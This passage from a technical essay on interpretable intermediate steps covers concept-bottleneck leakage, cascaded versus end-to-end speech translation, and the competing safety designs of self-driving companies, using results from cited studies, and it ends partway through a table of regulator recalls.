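### Stricter bottlenecks and their price

The simplest way to limit leakage is to pass on only yes-or-no answers, known as hard concepts. In the example with four species, A and B would then give the final stage the same input. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that researchers have recommended combining hard concepts with independent training, but that the combination lowers accuracy because the two parts can't adapt to each other.

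Replacing exact scores with hard concepts can have little effect on accuracy. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park (2026) found that accuracy fell from 67.5% to 67.3% on birds and from 39.3% to 38.0% on a set of 100 everyday categories. Park's own model also uses hard concepts, but it accounts for which ones tend to occur together. If a user confirms that a bird has a black crown, the model also raises its estimate for a black throat. This model reached 72.4% accuracy on the birds.

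That score is also far above the 37.5% that Saralajew and colleagues obtained from the individual labels. Hard concepts remove the extra information in a score like 0.73, but a long list of yes-or-no answers can still reveal the species. Eight answers can distinguish 256 species, and the bird models produce 112 answers. If a network first recognises the species and then reports its typical attributes, rounding won't prevent the final stage from recovering the species.

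Ordinary training requires each score to predict its concept but doesn't stop it from carrying other information. To reduce this leakage, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, add a penalty to the loss that pulls each score towards a fixed value, such as 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent. In the earlier example, this would pull the scores for species A and B together.

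To measure the effect, they left some properties out of the concept list and tested how well the model's internal scores predicted them. In one artificial task, the model had to name an object's shape, and the omitted property was its horizontal position:

| Model | Share of uncertainty about position that the scores remove | Accuracy on shape |
|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 28.1% | 99.9% |
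| Weak penalty | 10.7% | 92.7% |
| Medium penalty | 6.7% | 46.0% |
| Strong penalty | 0.0% | 24.9% |

The listed concepts contained little information about shape, so nearly all of the standard model's success had depended on leakage. On birds, where the concepts are more informative, the strong penalty lowered accuracy only from 77.6% to 73.5%. It also removed less of the leakage, as the corresponding share of uncertainty fell from 3.8% to 2.4%. Like hard concepts, the penalty limits the information a score can carry but doesn't ensure that the network computes the score from the right part of the bird.

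### Corrections that make the answer worse

Leakage also affects how a model responds to correction. Almudévar and colleagues found that correcting several concepts in a standard bottleneck model could increase its errors. Espinosa Zarlenga's extra loss addresses this when all the concepts are correct, but few users will check dozens of concepts for every case.

In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), trained bird models on 80 different sets of 50 concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders. With the extra loss, correcting all 50 concepts improved the answers on average. But in 91.2% of the orders, the average loss was at some point higher than before any corrections.

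One reason is that the final stage adapts to the network's mistakes during training. Suppose the network often misses a species' red wing in dim photographs, and the final stage has learned that a dim photograph with no red wing detected usually shows that species. If a user corrects the network's output by adding the red wing, the final stage receives a combination that was rare in training. As with removing only one of two shortcuts, correcting one error can expose another that it had been offsetting.

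Verghese and colleagues also proved that correcting a concept can increase the expected error by an arbitrarily large amount, even when the second of Espinosa Zarlenga's two conditions holds exactly and the first holds as closely as desired.

Their remedy penalises any single correction that raises the loss. If S is the set of concepts already corrected and i is the next one, the penalty is

max(0, loss after correcting S and i − loss after correcting S),

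averaged over randomly chosen sets and next concepts. Adding it reduced the share of harmful orders from 91.2% to 51.4% and the average worst increase in loss from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy without corrections stayed at about 78%. The remaining harm was therefore common but very small on average. The simulated corrections were always right, however, and a real expert who misjudges a beak could do more damage.

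## What intermediate steps cost in accuracy

The last premise in the case for checkable steps is that they lower accuracy by no more than users can accept. On retinal scans, the modular and end-to-end designs had the same error rate, but the strictest concept bottlenecks lost a lot of accuracy. A step can lower accuracy if it leaves out information, passes on errors, or was trained for a different goal. Someone also has to label the steps, but those labels can make a task learnable from far less data.

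### Information the step leaves out

The mutual information I(X; Y) measures, in bits, how much an input X reduces uncertainty about the correct answer Y. If a system computes an intermediate step T from X alone, then

I(T; Y) ≤ I(X; Y).

According to the data-processing inequality, processing an input cannot add information about the answer. A tissue map can make the evidence in a scan easier to use, but it can't contain more evidence than the scan.

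For example, suppose that some retinal diseases come in pairs that produce the same tissue map, and that a fifth of patients have a disease from one of these pairs. If the two diseases in each pair are equally common, the final stage can only guess between them, so its accuracy is at most

0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90%.

The map loses one bit of information for a fifth of the patients, or 0.2 bits per patient on average. More training data for the final stage won't raise the limit on accuracy. But if one disease in each pair is four times as common as the other, always choosing the more common one raises the limit to 96%.

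Developers rarely know this limit, but they can estimate it by training a classifier on correct versions of the step. In the audit that used the true bird concepts, the classifier reached only 37% accuracy. Errors in the labels make such estimates too low.

An end-to-end model avoids the limit only if it uses the extra information. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, tested this with speech. In a cascade, a speech recogniser writes a transcript and a text language model answers from it. Speech language models take in the recording directly, so they could also use the tone of voice. The table shows accuracy on two tasks where tone should matter:

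| System | Which of seven emotions? | Is it sarcastic? |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade (Whisper and Qwen2.5) | 51.8% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.9% | 68.1% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 43.6% | 52.8% |
| Ultravox | 39.8% | 57.7% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 30.2% | 61.0% |

Only Gemini clearly outperformed the cascade, and only on sarcasm. Its lead may come partly from a better language model, since the two systems use different ones.

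Billa removed that difference for Ultravox by pairing the recogniser with the same language model that Ultravox contains. When both systems chose the wrong topic for a news item, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. Billa also found words of the transcript in the internal states of speech models. Experiments that erased this information indicated that the models needed it. These models seem to produce a transcript internally, but users can't read or correct it.

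Some of the information that an intermediate step leaves out may be information a model would use as a shortcut. For example, cropping an X-ray to the hip joint removes the hospital markers at the edge. If those markers also predict fractures in the held-out test, cropping will appear to reduce accuracy, but the model would have lost that accuracy at another hospital even without the crop.

### Errors that pass from stage to stage

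Suppose a system has three stages, each right 95% of the time, and a mistake in any of them makes the answer wrong. If the mistakes are independent, the system is right in

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 85.7%

of cases. With ten such stages, accuracy would fall to 60%. To keep it at 90%, each of the ten would have to be right about 99% of the time.

Mistakes at different steps are rarely independent. Even so, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) prove in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* that the final error rate is at most the sum of the steps' error rates, each measured with correct results from the steps before it. Three steps with 5% error rates therefore give at least 85% accuracy, however their mistakes are related. Independent mistakes would give about 86%, close to this minimum, while accuracy would be 95% if all three steps failed on the same difficult cases.

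An example from *CVSS Corpus and Massively Multilingual Speech-to-Speech Translation* (2022) shows how one stage can make another's mistake worse. When a cascade translated a German sentence about Mogadishu into spoken English, its translation stage wrote the city's name as "UgoDIShu". The speech synthesiser treated this as four words, which made the result unintelligible. A direct model, which had no intermediate text, roughly copied the sound of the name, and people could understand it. Overall, though, the direct models in that study did not translate better than the cascades.

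A stage can also harm the next one by dividing the input badly. *Direct Speech Translation for Automatic Subtitling* (2022) describes a cascade that translates captions one block at a time. When a break is in the wrong place, the translation stage may not receive words it needs. The direct system scored an average of 3.9 points higher in BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely the wording matches a reference translation.

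### Stages with a different goal

Developers usually judge a speech recogniser by the share of words it gets wrong. A missing "not" counts the same as a missing "well", although only the first reverses the meaning of a sentence. When Billa tested systems on classifying film reviews as positive or negative, 66% of the errors that Ultravox shared with its matching cascade involved a faulty transcript.

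Joint training on the final error would teach the recogniser which words matter, but it can also encourage leakage. Lam, Schamoni and Riezler (2020), in *Cascaded Models With Cyclic Feedback For Direct Speech Translation*, kept the transcript as the only link between the stages. They first trained the recogniser and the translator separately, then used the quality of the translations to train the recogniser further. They also trained the translator on several transcripts of each recording so that it could tolerate spelling variations. On two German-to-English datasets, this cascade beat an end-to-end model with the same kinds of components and the same data by up to 3.8 and 5.1 BLEU points. The recogniser might still learn to write words that translate well but nobody said, which a person could detect by comparing the transcript with the recording.

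### What labelled steps make learnable

Labelling intermediate steps takes work, but it can make training much easier. Gülçehre and Bengio (2016) designed a task to show this in *Knowledge Matters*. Each image contains three small shapes, rotated and scaled at random, and the network must determine whether all three are of the same kind. One part of the network processes each of the image's 64 blocks separately, and another combines the results.

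In one version, the researchers trained the first part to name the shape in each block, or to report that the block was empty. In the other, a network with the same structure learned only from the final yes-or-no answers. The table shows error rates on new images, where guessing gives 50%:

| Training images | With labelled blocks | With final answers only |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 30.7% | 48.6% |
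| 40,000 | 3.1% | 36.0% |
| 80,000 | 0.01% | 12.4% |

Most other methods tested, including support vector machines and decision trees, did no better than guessing. But the network with labelled blocks received 64 extra labels per image, or more than five million for the largest training set. A program that draws the images can supply these labels for free, whereas a hospital would have to pay people to label its scans.

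Better training methods later removed most of the difference. Ramapuram and Webb (2018), in *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning*, reached 1% error on the set of 80,000 images with a small, general-purpose network and no labelled blocks. They used newer techniques, such as batch normalisation, which rescales signals between layers. They then created a harder task, deciding whether eight symbols could be sorted into matching pairs. After 100 million examples, a standard image network, ResNet-34, averaged 79% accuracy. A new design that adds up evidence for each type of symbol across the image reached 100%, also without symbol labels. So a failure to learn from final answers alone doesn't prove that a task requires labelled steps.

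**Tasks with no partial credit.** For some tasks, theory shows that the difference is fundamental. Wies and colleagues consider a string of d bits, half of which matter. The network has to learn to tell whether the number of ones among those bits is odd or even, without being told which bits they are. A rule that uses even one wrong bit is right exactly half the time. Getting closer to the correct rule therefore doesn't lower the error, so the gradient gives the network almost no information about which bits matter.

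There are about 600 million ways to choose 16 bits from 32. If the training data also include the result for each pair of bits, then for each pair of pairs, and so on, the first step involves choosing among only 496 pairs. Wies and colleagues prove that with these intermediate labels, the number of training updates needed grows only polynomially with the number of bits. Without them, the number that gradient-based training needs grows exponentially.

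The result extends to every task that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn some of these tasks from final answers alone, but a simple network can learn them from labelled steps. The proof requires correct labels for all the steps and assumes that each step depends on only a few earlier results. So someone must already know how to divide the task into steps, which is often the hard part in medicine.

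**Counting examples instead of computation.** The result in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* that a chain's length needn't matter when its steps are supplied concerns only the number of examples, not the computation. If one unknown rule produces all T steps, the number needed is at most

(c/ε) · (log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)),

where ε is the error rate the user will tolerate, δ is the accepted risk that learning fails, and c depends on the family of possible rules but not on T. With answers alone, growth in proportion to T is the worst case. The number can also grow at almost any slower rate, or not at all. For a chain of 100 steps, the labels could therefore reduce the number of examples roughly a hundredfold or make hardly any difference. The result assumes that the family contains the true rule and is not too flexible, and that each question has one correct answer.

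For a simple set of candidate rules, *CoT Information* (2025) measures how many answer-only examples one example with steps is worth. Suppose every candidate that gets at least 1% of the answers wrong also gets the steps wrong in at least 20% of cases. An example with steps is then worth roughly 20 answer-only examples, because it exposes a bad candidate about 20 times as often. Steps that merely repeat the answer add nothing.

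**Testing with fewer examples.** Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's bound for accidents that require several parts to fail together also applies when testers see no failures. After a million random tests without a failure, their formula gives 99% confidence that a single detector fails less than once in about 54,000 cases. If an accident requires two such detectors to fail at once, and their failures are independent, the limit is about one in two billion.

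Independence between failures lowers accuracy in a chain, where any failure spoils the answer, but it makes backup systems safer, because all of them have to fail. A real system usually contains both arrangements. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua bound its total failure rate by twice the sum of its parts' failure rates, plus the rate of failures that happen while every part works. They assume this last rate is close to zero and give a bursting tyre as an example of such a failure. But tests of the parts can't reveal the rate, and it would also include failures caused by a missing kind of part or a badly chosen interface.

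### Speech translation

Researchers have compared the two designs in speech translation. A cascade transcribes a recording and then translates the text, while a direct model translates the audio without transcribing it first. At an annual competition, the best English-to-German cascade led the best direct model by 7.4 BLEU points in 2018 and 1.6 in 2019. In 2020 it led by 1.0 when the organisers divided the audio into segments, but trailed by 0.24 when the teams did this themselves.

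Bentivogli, Cettolo and colleagues (2021), in *Cascade versus Direct Speech Translation*, checked the apparent tie with people. They built one system of each type for three target languages and ran them on the same 550 segments of English talks. Professional translators then corrected the results while listening to the audio. The table shows roughly how many edits they made per 100 words:

| Translation into | Cascade | Direct |
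|---|---|---|
| German | 28.7 | 30.2 |
| Spanish | 30.0 | 28.2 |
| Italian | 25.7 | 26.1 |

Only the Spanish difference was statistically significant, but the two kinds of system made different mistakes. Across the three languages, annotators found 506 errors in recognizing speech for the cascades and 407 for the direct models. In smaller samples, the direct models left out 254 words and the cascades 197. The direct models seemed better at using pauses and intonation. For example, when a speaker said "Photos like this: construction going on", the Italian cascade produced the equivalent of "Photos like this construction".

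Annotators could easily find the cascades' mishearings in the transcript. For the direct models, they had to infer mishearings from translations of similar-sounding words, and Bentivogli and colleagues warn that the annotators may have missed some. The more transparent design can therefore look worse simply because more of its errors are visible.

The amount of training data also affects the comparison. *Attention-Passing Models for Robust and Data-Efficient End-to-End Speech Translation* (2019) found that a direct model beat a comparable cascade when both trained on the full dataset, but not when they trained on parts of it. An intermediate transcript lets a speech translation system learn from transcribed recordings and translated texts, which are plentiful, so it needs fewer recordings paired with translations, which are scarce.

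Large language models have improved both designs. *End-to-end Automatic Speech Recognition and Speech Translation* (2025) connected speech encoders to language models but still trailed a cascade from English to German. The largest comparison is by Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues (2025), in *Hearing to Translate*, who tested six speech language models against 12 cascades and four older direct models on 16 benchmarks. Cascades were the most reliable overall, but the best speech language models matched or beat them in many settings. These are some of the scores, from an automatic measure of translation quality on a scale from 0 to 100:

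| System | Clear speech, from English | Clear speech, into English | Online videos, from English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade: Whisper and Aya | 93.2 | 92.6 | 66.2 |
| Cascade: Seamless and Aya | 93.2 | 91.1 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 94.4 | 93.5 | 66.3 |
| Voxtral | 94.7 | 91.8 | 65.2 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 71.0 | 88.1 | 39.8 |

Differences of less than two points are hard for people to notice, so the best systems of both types are about equal here. The two cascades differ only in their recogniser, Whisper or Seamless. They translate clear English speech equally well, but on the videos, which often have background noise, the cascade with Seamless scores 30 points lower. A developer who sees this can replace the recogniser and keep the translator.

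Swapping stages also helped Papi and colleagues find the source of a gender bias. With Whisper as the recogniser, the relative gap between the system's accuracy on male and female characters was 26% with one language model and −4% with another (a negative gap favours women). They concluded that the bias came mainly from the text stage.

Results from 2026 are mixed on whether end-to-end models are more accurate than cascades. In *Ti-Audio* (2026), a speech language model for Tibetan, which has little training data, outperformed the cascades it was compared with. In *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (2026), the ranking depended on the measure. On one test set, the speech language model Qwen3-Omni produced the best translated text, scoring 0.838 against 0.646 for a three-stage cascade. But when the researchers scored transcripts of the spoken output, a two-stage cascade came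 first.

Transcribing first therefore reduces accuracy little or not at all for widely spoken languages. But transcripts are unusually good intermediate steps, because they preserve most of what a translator needs and people have already produced vast numbers of them. A list of bird attributes leaves out more of what a classifier needs, and people have produced far fewer such lists.

### When the modular design wins

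Average accuracy also depends on how often conditions change. Suppose an end-to-end model and a modular system have these accuracies:

| | Familiar cases | Changed cases |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end | 90% | 60% |
| Modular | 85.7% | 83% |

If p is the share of changed cases, the two averages are equal when

90 − 30p = 85.7 − 2.7p,

which gives p = 4.3/27.3, or about 16%. If 10% of cases are changed, the end-to-end model is still ahead, at 87.0% against 85.4%. At 30%, the modular system leads by 84.9% to 81.0%. In general,

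break-even share = lead on familiar cases / (lead on familiar cases + deficit on changed cases),

where the lead and the deficit are those of the end-to-end model.

Billa's experiments provide numbers for this formula. Gemini 2.0 Flash was 2.0 points more accurate than the cascade at judging whether spoken film reviews were positive when the recordings were clean. It was 5.6 points less accurate than the cascade when background voices were as loud as the speaker. The break-even share is 2.0/(2.0 + 5.6), or about 26%, so the cascade is the better choice if more than that share of recordings are that noisy. The share may be different for the newer models Google has since released.

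Before release, developers usually know only the two systems' accuracy on familiar cases, which a held-out test measures. They can measure accuracy on changed cases only for changes they have thought of, and the result may not apply to others. In the invented example, the break-even share depends heavily on the modular system's 83% accuracy on changed cases. If that accuracy were 70%, the break-even share would rise to 30%, and below 60% the modular system would never be more accurate overall. Accuracy on changed cases can also depend on how quickly someone notices the problem and fixes it, as with the eye hospital's new scanner.

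The share of changed cases is usually the hardest quantity to predict, because it depends on who uses the system and what they change later. It can also differ greatly between users. If one in ten hospitals buys a new scanner, 10% of all cases may be changed, and the end-to-end model is more accurate on average. But every case is changed at the hospitals with the new scanner, and the end-to-end model is 23 points worse there.

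## Self-driving cars: one network or checked stages

Self-driving cars are the largest commercial test of whether to use one network or checked stages. Tesla and the British company Wayve train a single network to drive. Mobileye combines separate systems that can overrule each other, while Waymo and the chip maker NVIDIA add checks to networks they train end to end. All five companies have a financial interest in which design works better.

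### The case for one network

Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, explained in late 2025 why the company chose an end-to-end network. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes his argument that corrections "flow all the way from controls to sensor inputs". The driving error therefore determines what information the network keeps, and engineers don't have to define an interface between stages.

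Elluswamy also argues that human judgement is hard to write down as rules. *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, a blog post that reproduces his reasons, gives his example of a car that must either drive through a large puddle or briefly enter the oncoming lane. Entering that lane is normally dangerous, but here the driver can see that it is empty. A programmer would have to decide how large a puddle justifies entering the lane at each speed and level of visibility, while a network can learn the trade-off from human driving. The post argues in reply that the network might learn only to swerve around large, dark, reflective patches, and so would also swerve around a sheet of black plastic. That would be a shortcut, but the example is hypothetical.

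Wayve makes a similar case against hand-made interfaces in *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle* (Hawke, E and colleagues, 2021), which points out that a fixed list of object types may not cover a pedestrian walking a bicycle. In 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. US crash investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. With each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. The interface contributed to the failure, although engineers could have kept the positions without giving up the object list.

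The other main argument is scale. According to Teslarati, Tesla's cars generate the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day. Wayve has less data but collects it from many countries and types of car. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, describes giving journalists rides in Tokyo four months after the company first drove there, in a car model also new to the company. This is good evidence that the network adapts quickly, but a few demonstration rides can't show how often it fails.

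Kendall warns that combining rules with a learned driver can produce "the worst of both worlds". But Wayve doesn't reject separate checks altogether. Hawke and colleagues accept that readable methods can protect a car against specific, known failures, and Understanding AI found a "safety expert sub-system" in Wayve's diagram of its design.

Tesla's and Wayve's arguments both suit their products. Tesla sells cars without lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, so it benefits if data can make up for simpler hardware. Wayve sells software to carmakers that use different sensors, so it needs one network that works with all of them. Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan lists Mercedes-Benz, Nissan and Stellantis among Wayve's investors.

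### Mobileye's case for separate systems

Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, and its technology chief, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, concede that a readable description of the scene can leave out something a driver needs. In *Autonomous decisions* (2024), they argue that the loss is worth accepting because separate parts need far less data, a claim they also made in 2016. Tractors, for example, appear at the roadside much more often than in front of a car. A network that must label every vehicle learns from all the tractors, while one that learns only from steering and braking learns mainly from the few that affected the driver.

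This argument supports readable outputs, but not necessarily separate training. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz suspect that Tesla's network also outputs a description of the scene, because Tesla's cars display surrounding objects and the company bought 2,000 lidars, presumably to produce accurate training labels.

Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz also object to training a network to imitate people. Most drivers slow down at a stop sign without stopping completely, so a network that predicts what a driver would do learns to roll through. The network has learned to match its labels, so this isn't a shortcut. The labels themselves are wrong, as they were for the hiring tool that learned from past decisions. Tesla removed rolling stops from the training data, which the two describe as moving the hand-written rules from the car's software to the software that selects its data. Hand-written rules don't guarantee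 lawful driving either. In 2022, before Tesla adopted its end-to-end design, it recalled about 54,000 cars because its engineers had programmed them to roll through some stop signs.

**When easy sensors hide a difficult one.** Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, a set of slides from 2024, also present a mathematical example of what they call the shortcut learning problem. A car has to make a yes-or-no decision y, which is +1 or −1, from three sensors:

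- radar: x₁ = y · r₁
- lidar: x₂ = y · r₂
- camera: x₃ = y · r₃ · x₄ · x₅

Each r is usually 1, but with a small probability ε it is −1 and that sensor is wrong. The errors are independent. Radar and lidar give the answer directly. The camera's number x₃ looks random until the network learns to multiply it by x₄ and x₅, two other random numbers in the image.

Suppose a car has three sensors, and each fails independently with probability ε, or one in a thousand. If engineers train a separate network for each sensor and take a majority vote, the car is wrong only when at least two sensors fail at once. This happens about 3ε² of the time, or three times in a million.

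A single network trained on all the inputs learns to use radar and lidar first. These two disagree in about two cases per thousand, and the network then has to guess, so it is wrong about once in a thousand cases. The camera could settle the disagreements, but the other cases provide little training signal for learning to use it, because the network already gets almost all of them right. If learning to use the camera alone takes T training steps, then according to the theorem in the slides, the single network stays at an error of ε for about T/ε steps. Here ε is about 1/1,000, so if T is a million, the network would stay at that error for about a billion steps.

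The example shows how a network can ignore useful evidence even when it has data from every sensor. But it doesn't rule out joint training, because engineers could train each sensor's network separately and then fine-tune them together. The advantage of voting also depends on the sensors' errors being independent. If all three sensors fail together in one situation in 100,000, such as in heavy snow, the error rate is at least ten in a million, more than three times the calculated rate.

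**A guardian and a fallback.** A majority vote doesn't work when three systems propose three different paths. Mobileye therefore gives the systems different jobs. The primary system proposes a path, the guardian judges whether it is valid, and the fallback supplies another path if the guardian rejects it. The car makes a mistake only in these cases:

| Primary | Guardian | Fallback | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
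| Wrong | Wrongly accepts | Any | Car follows a bad path |
| Wrong | Rightly rejects | Wrong | Car follows a bad path |
| Right | Wrongly rejects | Wrong | Car follows a bad path |

Each row requires two failures, so if each system fails with probability ε and the failures are independent, the total probability is at most about 3ε², as with the vote. The guardian's task is easier than the other two systems' because it can check a path without having to find one.

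Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz aim for 10 million hours of driving between failures. In their example, a car's software fails once per million hours because of 1,000 rare situations, each of which occurs once per billion hours. Reaching the target means fixing 900 of them. They estimate that this would take around three years, because a fleet of a million cars, each driving an hour a day, would meet one such situation a day.

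Their estimate is too low for the example they chose. As engineers fix situations, fewer remain, so each new one takes longer to find, and finding 900 would take about 2,300 days, or more than six years. But Tesla's fleet drives 500 years per day, or about 4.4 million hours, which would shorten the search to about a year and a half if every failure produced a usable recording. If the same failure rate came from a million situations, each a thousand times rarer, even that fleet would need more than 1,400 years to find enough of them one at a time. Tesla and Wayve expect that fixing one situation will often fix similar ones, and the argument depends largely on whether they are right. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz acknowledge that nobody knows how the rare situations are distributed.

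Mobileye also has a commercial reason to favour separate parts. It sells carmakers products ranging from driver assistance to fully driverless systems, and its *Compound AI* (2025) presents the modular design as the basis for all of them.

### Waymo: joint training with a separate check

Waymo's cars carry paying passengers without a driver. The company's December 2025 post, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, describes a large model with three main parts:

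1. A sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data. It outputs a list of objects and their properties, along with learned embeddings.
2. A vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire beside a clear lane, for example, it can signal that the car should turn around.
3. A decoder uses both to predict what other road users will do, draw a map of the road and plan the car's path.

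Waymo trains these parts jointly. It uses embeddings because driving has "a lot of richness that is very hard to engineer", as its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told Understanding AI. Engineers can use the readable objects to build simulations and judge the planned path, and can compare them with the objects known to be in a scene.

The large model is too slow to run in a car, so Waymo trains a smaller one to imitate it. A separate validation layer then checks every path the smaller model proposes.

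In its August 2026 post, Waymo also rejects the older modular design, which has one program for pedestrians, another for tracking cars and another for traffic lights. It calls this "modular spaghetti" and considers it unmaintainable at scale. Waymo's position is therefore closer to Tesla's than it appears from the public argument. Both train large networks on the final driving task, but Waymo keeps more readable outputs and adds a layer that can reject a path.

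The layer provides less protection the more failures it shares with the driving model. Waymo describes it as "AI-based", so it too may have learned shortcuts. The December post also lists the driving model's outputs, which include signals for validating the path. If the layer relied only on those signals, it would miss any pedestrian that the model had missed. Waymo's descriptions don't include the number of dangerous paths the layer catches, which is needed to work out its effect on safety.

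Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems "are not able to meet our safety bar" at Waymo's scale (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*). Waymo has tried these systems, so it is well placed to judge them. But Axios points out that strict safety standards would also favour a company with a long head start in testing.

### NVIDIA: two drivers and a referee

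NVIDIA runs two complete driving systems in the same car. *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), Nikkei Business' sponsored report on an industry event in Japan, describes how a classical system and a reasoning system each propose a path, and an arbitration layer chooses between them in real time. The reasoning system comes from the Alpamayo family of models, the largest of which, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 34 billion weights. NVIDIA compresses it to about 2 billion to fit in a car. Tech Defused reports that engineers spent five to seven years on the classical system and can trace all of its decisions.

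Unlike a simple safety check, this arrangement includes a classical system that can drive the car itself, so the arbiter has another path ready if it rejects the learned one. But when the two paths differ, the arbiter has to pick the better one. A cautious arbiter that nearly always chose the classical path would make the car only as capable as the classical system, while one that nearly always chose the learned path would provide little protection.

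NVIDIA sells the chips and sensor platform that such systems run on, and running two systems takes more computing than running one. It also took part in a funding round for Wayve, so it can profit from either approach.

Other companies are moving in the same direction. At the Japanese event, Yuji Fujita of the consultancy PwC said the mainstream approach combines rule-based safety limits with end-to-end AI. GM's *Compound AI* likewise describes the industry as keeping end-to-end learning while restoring some structure. PwC has services to sell and GM has cars to sell, and a design's popularity doesn't prove that it is safer.

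### Shortcuts in learned driving

Researchers have found several shortcuts in networks that learn by imitating drivers. One is to repeat the previous action. Suppose a camera records ten images a second and a driver brakes for three seconds. In 29 of the 30 braking images, the driver was already braking in the previous image, so a network that copies the previous action is right for 97% of them. But a car that relied on this rule would never start to brake.

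De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) studied this problem in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*. They showed the previous action on the screen of several video games and trained networks to imitate an expert player. The networks predicted the expert's actions better on held-out recordings but played worse. The paper also cites a driving experiment in which a network that saw past images predicted the driver's actions better than one that didn't, but had about twice as many collisions when it drove.

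A driving network can take this shortcut even when its input is a readable scene description. Waymo's researchers Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) built *ChauffeurNet*, a driving network that received a drawn map of the road and surrounding objects instead of camera images. The network could still work out the car's next movement by extending its past path, so they removed the past path from half of the training examples. A check of the map could have found every object correct even if the planner was ignoring them.

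Many researchers compare planners by how closely their paths match recorded drives, without letting the planner control a car. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) examined nuScenes, a widely used collection of such recordings, and found that the car drives straight ahead in about 74% of the data. Planners could score well mainly by using the car's own speed and motion, and a small network that received no camera images was competitive with much more complex systems.

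The average error can hide dangerous mistakes. In an invented example, a car is travelling at 10 metres per second, and a planner predicts that it will keep that speed and be 30 metres ahead after three seconds. If the driver slows down slightly, the prediction is wrong by perhaps a metre. If a child runs out and the driver brakes hard, the car stops after about 8 metres and the prediction is wrong by 22 metres. But if this happens in one of 1,000 recordings, the 22-metre error adds only about 2 centimetres to the average.

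Testing a planner in a simulator, where its decisions affect what happens next, reveals more of these problems but not all of them. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) examines leading systems in the CARLA driving simulator, which gives each system target points along its route, in the centre of the correct lane. A car that has drifted can recover by heading for the next point, without having learned to find the lane. Steering this way also makes it cut corners when the next point is beyond a turn.

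Jaeger and colleagues found and reduced the target-point shortcut without giving up end-to-end learning. They redesigned how their network combined the target point with the image, and also changed how it predicted speed and learned from data. Their system scored 11 points higher than the best earlier one on a demanding CARLA benchmark, where the score runs from 0 to 100 and falls with each collision or traffic violation. The gain came from all these changes together, so it doesn't measure how much the shortcut alone had lowered the score.

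### Does the stated reasoning determine the path?

Some newer models output their reasoning along with the planned path, which could give people another step to check. NVIDIA suggests using Alpamayo 2 Super's explanations to find out whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or the choice of action, but this works only if the path depends on the explanation.

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) tested whether the planned path depends on the reasoning in vision-language models trained to explain a driving decision and then plan a path. Removing the reasoning affected the quality of the plans only slightly, while removing information about the car's motion and route made them much worse. The models also paid more attention to this information than to the reasoning when planning. The researchers concluded that the reasoning was mostly a by-product of training. A concept model can bypass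 its named concepts in a similar way.

Developers can train for agreement between the explanation and the path. NVIDIA's 2025 paper on Alpamayo-R1, an earlier model in the same family, reported that reinforcement learning improved this agreement by 37%. But agreement doesn't show that the explanation controls the car. A model could plan to slow down because of its recent speed and then output that it is slowing for a pedestrian who happens to be nearby. Changing the explanation tests this more directly. If "the pedestrian is waiting" becomes "the pedestrian is stepping into the road" and the planned path stays the same, the path doesn't depend on that sentence.

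### Crash records, recalls and investigations

Waymo has the stronger public evidence for driving without human supervision. In its December 2025 post, Waymo reported well over 100 million driverless miles, with less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers would have had. By August 2026 it had passed 200 million miles. In a 2024 study with Waymo, the insurer Swiss Re examined 25.3 million miles of driving and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than with human drivers. Waymo took part in both analyses, but a company has less room to favour itself when counting insurance claims than when deciding which failures matter.

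In November 2025, Tesla reported about 5 million miles per major collision with its Full Self-Driving software engaged, against about 700,000 for the average US driver. But a person in each Tesla had to watch the road and take over when necessary. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz cite data from a public website where drivers record their trips, which showed that one version of the software needed a critical intervention about every 300 miles in 2024. The two figures cover different versions of the software, and few interventions prevent a major collision. Still, Tesla's figure is about 17,000 times the distance between critical interventions, so human drivers may have contributed a great deal to it.

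The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has dealt with problems in both companies' cars:

| Date | Company | Action | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Tesla | Recall of about 363,000 cars | Unsafe behaviour at junctions, including incomplete stops |
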